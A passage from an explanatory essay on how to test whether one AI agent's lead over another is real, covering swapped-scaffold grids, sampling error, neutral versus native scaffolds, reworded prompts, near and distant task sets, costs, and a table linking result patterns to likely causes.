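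The gap in A's scaffold is therefore 11 + 9 = 20, and the gap in B's is 11 − 9 = 2. In the native gap, the two bonuses of 4.5 cancel, which leaves 11 points from the models minus 1 from the scaffolds. The bonuses are equal by definition, so they cancel in every two-by-two grid. A native gap can therefore look ordinary even when the models depend heavily on their own scaffolds, and detecting that dependence requires the swapped runs.

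These scores are evidence that A's model is better at this job on average across the two scaffolds. They also suggest that each model works better in its own scaffold. But they don't show that A's model leads by 11 points in general, because the lead could be different in a third scaffold or on other kinds of task. The 2-point lead in B's scaffold is too small to show that A's model is ahead there.

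Sampling error makes even the safer conclusions uncertain. If each score came from 100 independent pass-or-fail tasks, the 95% interval for the average lead would run from about 1.5 to 20.5 points. The difference between the two leads, 18 points, would have an interval from about −1 to 37, so the interaction might be due to chance. Measuring that difference as precisely as the average lead would take four times as many tasks.

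The grid also can't show whether each scaffold helps its own model or hampers the other. Testing both models on a neutral scaffold, made by neither lab, can help distinguish the two. If A scores about 62 there and B about 50, the native scaffolds are adding 8 to 10 points to their own models. If A scores about 70 and B about 60, the native scaffolds add nothing to their own models, and each takes 8 to 10 points off the other lab's model. The second result would be a reason to recheck the transcripts, since a scaffold may connect to the other lab's model through a faulty conversion layer.

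Arjmandi's experiment contains part of such a grid. GPT-5.5 led Claude Opus 4.8 by 6.8 points when each ran in its native scaffold and by 4.4 points when both ran in a neutral one. With only 80 tasks, the difference between these gaps could be due to chance rather than the scaffold. Opus's average also hides the opposite effects on repository and contest tasks mentioned in the first section.

A gap should be credited to the scaffold only if swapping scaffolds changes the results more than rerunning the same one does. On the hardest tasks in Liu and Han's study, changing the scaffold altered about as many outcomes as a rerun did, while changing the model altered twice as many. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports that one of four models ranked first at following banking rules with one scaffold and last with another. But the interaction between model and scaffold was not statistically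 significant, and the researchers treat the change in rank as a warning rather than a finding.

Very large gaps take less work to test. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) found that frontier models solved 50 to 80 more problems than weaker ones on sets of 80. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 solved only one or two fewer problems in OpenCode than in their native scaffolds, so the frontier models' lead did not depend on those scaffolds.

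### One scaffold for all, or the best for each?

If model A leads model B by 20 points in one scaffold and 2 in another, people will disagree about which figure is fair. Some want every model to run in the same fixed scaffold. The scaffold's average effect then cancels out of the comparison, anyone can repeat the test, and no lab can gain by tuning its own scaffold to the benchmark. Epoch AI thinks a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent is usually enough for comparing models.

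The case for giving each model its best scaffold is that nobody uses a model without one, and a poor scaffold can hide what a model can do. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) kept the model fixed and gave it a context window of only 20,480 tokens. The model solved 72 of 169 tasks, up from 43, when the scaffold shortened old tool results and responded to repeated or stalled work. Like Anthropic, Lewis concludes that an evaluation tests the model and the scaffold together. Epoch AI also recommends using leading products such as Claude Code to find out what is possible at the frontier.

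The two camps mostly answer different questions. Testing every model with the same locked scaffold shows which model does better with that software, while testing each with its best scaffold shows which lab's system does better. Using one kind of result to answer the other question can lead to wrong conclusions.

Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2026 that every agent benchmark publish a "Harness Card" describing the scaffold. The card covers the limits on a run, the tools, how the scaffold shortens the history, when it retries, what it records, how it checks the output and what permissions the agent has. Evaluators comparing models would either keep the scaffold fixed or vary it deliberately, using at least a two-by-two grid of models and scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues accept the objection that deployed products always include a scaffold, but argue that a ranking of models still has to isolate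 the model.

Official guidance has not settled how to test a particular gap between agents. A July 2026 best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, excludes agent evaluations from its scope and refers readers elsewhere for scaffold design.

Critics of using one scaffold for every model object that no scaffold is neutral, and Zhang and colleagues accept this. In METR's preliminary measurements, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, although METR had built both scaffolds for general use. Using either scaffold for both models would therefore favour one of them. *Beyond Final Scores* used Claude Code, Anthropic's own product, as its shared scaffold. Opus 4.7 led GPT-5.5 by 0.076 with that scaffold, but by 0.057 when GPT-5.5 ran in Codex.

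Mu, Shen and Shu (2026) offer an explanation in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*. They trained a small model on simple web tasks, with each prompt listing the instruction, the state of the page and the available actions in a fixed order. Reversing that order removed no information and left the best action in every situation unchanged, but the model's success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%. Training had made the model's choices depend on the prompt's layout. A lab that trains its model mostly in its own scaffold could create a milder version of the same dependence.

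They also found that the better scaffold can score lower in a test with fixed models. One new scaffold let the model make two clicks at once. The trained model did worse with it at first, but after further training in it, the model did better than a copy given the same amount of extra training in the old scaffold. A low score in a neutral scaffold may therefore reflect unfamiliarity with the scaffold as well as lack of skill.

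This evidence comes from a two-billion-parameter model with deliberately narrow training, and even that model performed well when the list of actions appeared in a different format. The effects on stronger models in mature scaffolds are much smaller. Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 93% and 95% in all three of Liu and Han's scaffolds on their larger set of tasks. Some pairs of model and scaffold showed larger gaps. For example, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently because it did not continue responses that had reached a length limit.

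Zhang and colleagues' grid is weaker evidence against neutral scaffolds than it first appears. They compared three pairs of models across three pairs of scaffolds, and the models' order reversed in six of the nine comparisons. But they had picked models of nearly equal strength, which makes frequent reversals likely. If the models had been equally good, chance alone would have produced 4.5 reversals on average.

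The choice of neutral scaffold probably matters little for a gap of 20 points, as long as the scaffold works properly with both models. But it could change which model scores higher when the gap is 5 points, so the evaluator should then use two neutral scaffolds of different design.

### Reword the prompt

Someone who has not seen the results should write two or three new versions of the instructions, with the same requirements and an explicit description of the files to submit. Both agents then attempt every version. If B's score rises and A's does not, B probably misunderstood the original instructions.

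Testing with reworded instructions works best in more than one scaffold, because the scaffold adds its own instructions. Liu and Han cite a study by Mahmud and colleagues (2026) in which one model was least affected by rewording in mini-SWE-agent and a different model was least affected in OpenCode.

### Choose near and distant tasks

All the checks so far concern the same kind of job. To find out how far A's lead extends, the evaluator needs to choose a set of new tasks before running either agent on any of them. Otherwise, the evaluator could too easily keep only the tasks that confirm the first impression.

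Near tasks involve the same kind of work on different material. For agents A and B, these could use three papers from different fields of machine learning, all published after both models' training data ended. If A's lead disappears on these tasks, it was probably due to something peculiar to the first paper, such as code that A's model had seen in training.

Distant tasks should cover the rest of research work, which even a large collection may not do. *Beyond Final Scores* has 36 tasks, from training models to solving puzzles, but in all of them the agent starts with a weak working solution and tries to raise a score that a program calculates. None requires the agent to choose a research question or explain a result to a colleague.

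A better starting point is Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a list of more than sixty tasks that make up the work of a frontier AI company. It is named after O\*NET, a US database of occupations and their tasks. Epoch AI made the list partly to stop forecasters from relying on whatever is easiest to measure. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists the six categories of tasks as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Each category has subcategories. Those under Run, for example, cover monitoring training runs, keeping computing clusters healthy and keeping a deployed model available to users.

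Reproducing a paper probably draws most on Build, Run and Analyze. A fair sample of distant tasks could be two tasks picked at random from each of the six categories. These might include deciding whether to scale up a training method, fixing a training run that has gone wrong and writing a memo on the main results.

Epoch AI split a task in two if AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. An evaluator can reverse this rule and replace one of any two tasks that seem likely to become automatable together, since they may well test the same skill. Epoch AI's 0-to-5 ratings of current automation can help the evaluator avoid tasks that both agents would fail or both would complete easily. The ratings are subjective and date from June 2026, so a trial run with a third agent is a useful check.

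Some tasks on the list, such as running a large cluster, are hard to turn into a test. The evaluator should record which tasks they left out, because the results don't measure the gap on those tasks. Tasks that call for judgement need human graders who don't know which agent did the work.

Twelve distant tasks can confirm a strong, broad lead but would usually miss a modest one. If the agents were equally good, one or the other would win at least ten of the twelve about 4% of the time, so ten wins for A would be fairly convincing. But if A has a 63% chance of leading on each task, as in the earlier forecast for frontier models, it would win ten or more only about one time in eight.

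Cost is another constraint. Two models in three scaffolds with three attempts each make 18 runs per task. At the average costs for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in *Beyond Final Scores*, that is about $960 per task, or about $15,000 for the original paper, three near tasks and twelve distant ones. Using all three scaffolds only for the original paper and the near tasks, and one shared scaffold for the distant tasks, would halve the cost. This loses fairly little, because the order of two models usually depends more on the kind of task than on the scaffold.

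*Beyond Final Scores* also shows why a lead on similar tasks is not enough to establish a general lead. The researchers used another model to automatically improve a scaffold, based on three tasks about making systems faster. The new scaffold raised average scores by 0.12 on those tasks and by 0.06 on other tasks of the same kind, but showed no clear gain on unrelated kinds of task. An evaluator who had tested only similar tasks would have thought the improvement was general.

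### Match the pattern to an explanation

| What happens to A's lead | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| It disappears when both agents repeat the task | Luck |
| It is wide in average runs but narrow in the best runs | A is more consistent, but B can do nearly as well |
| It shrinks when both agents have more time or tokens | The limit held B back |
| It disappears after a repair to the grader or the machine | A fault in the evaluation setup |
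| It disappears with clearer instructions because B improves | B misunderstood the task |
| Both models score high in A's scaffold and low in B's | A has the better scaffold for this job |
| It is wide in A's scaffold and narrow or reversed in B's | Each scaffold suits its own model or hampers the other |
| It appears in every scaffold but not on other papers | Contamination or something else peculiar to the first paper |
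| It appears on other papers but not on distant tasks | Specialised training or a narrow skill |
| It appears in every scaffold and on most distant tasks | A's model is stronger in general |

More than one row can apply to the same gap. In the invented grid, A's model was better on average and each scaffold also suited its own model, so A's lead depended on both.

Test results can't distinguish specialised training from a narrow skill that a model acquired another way. This hardly matters for predicting the next gap, because in both cases A should lead on other papers and have little advantage elsewhere.
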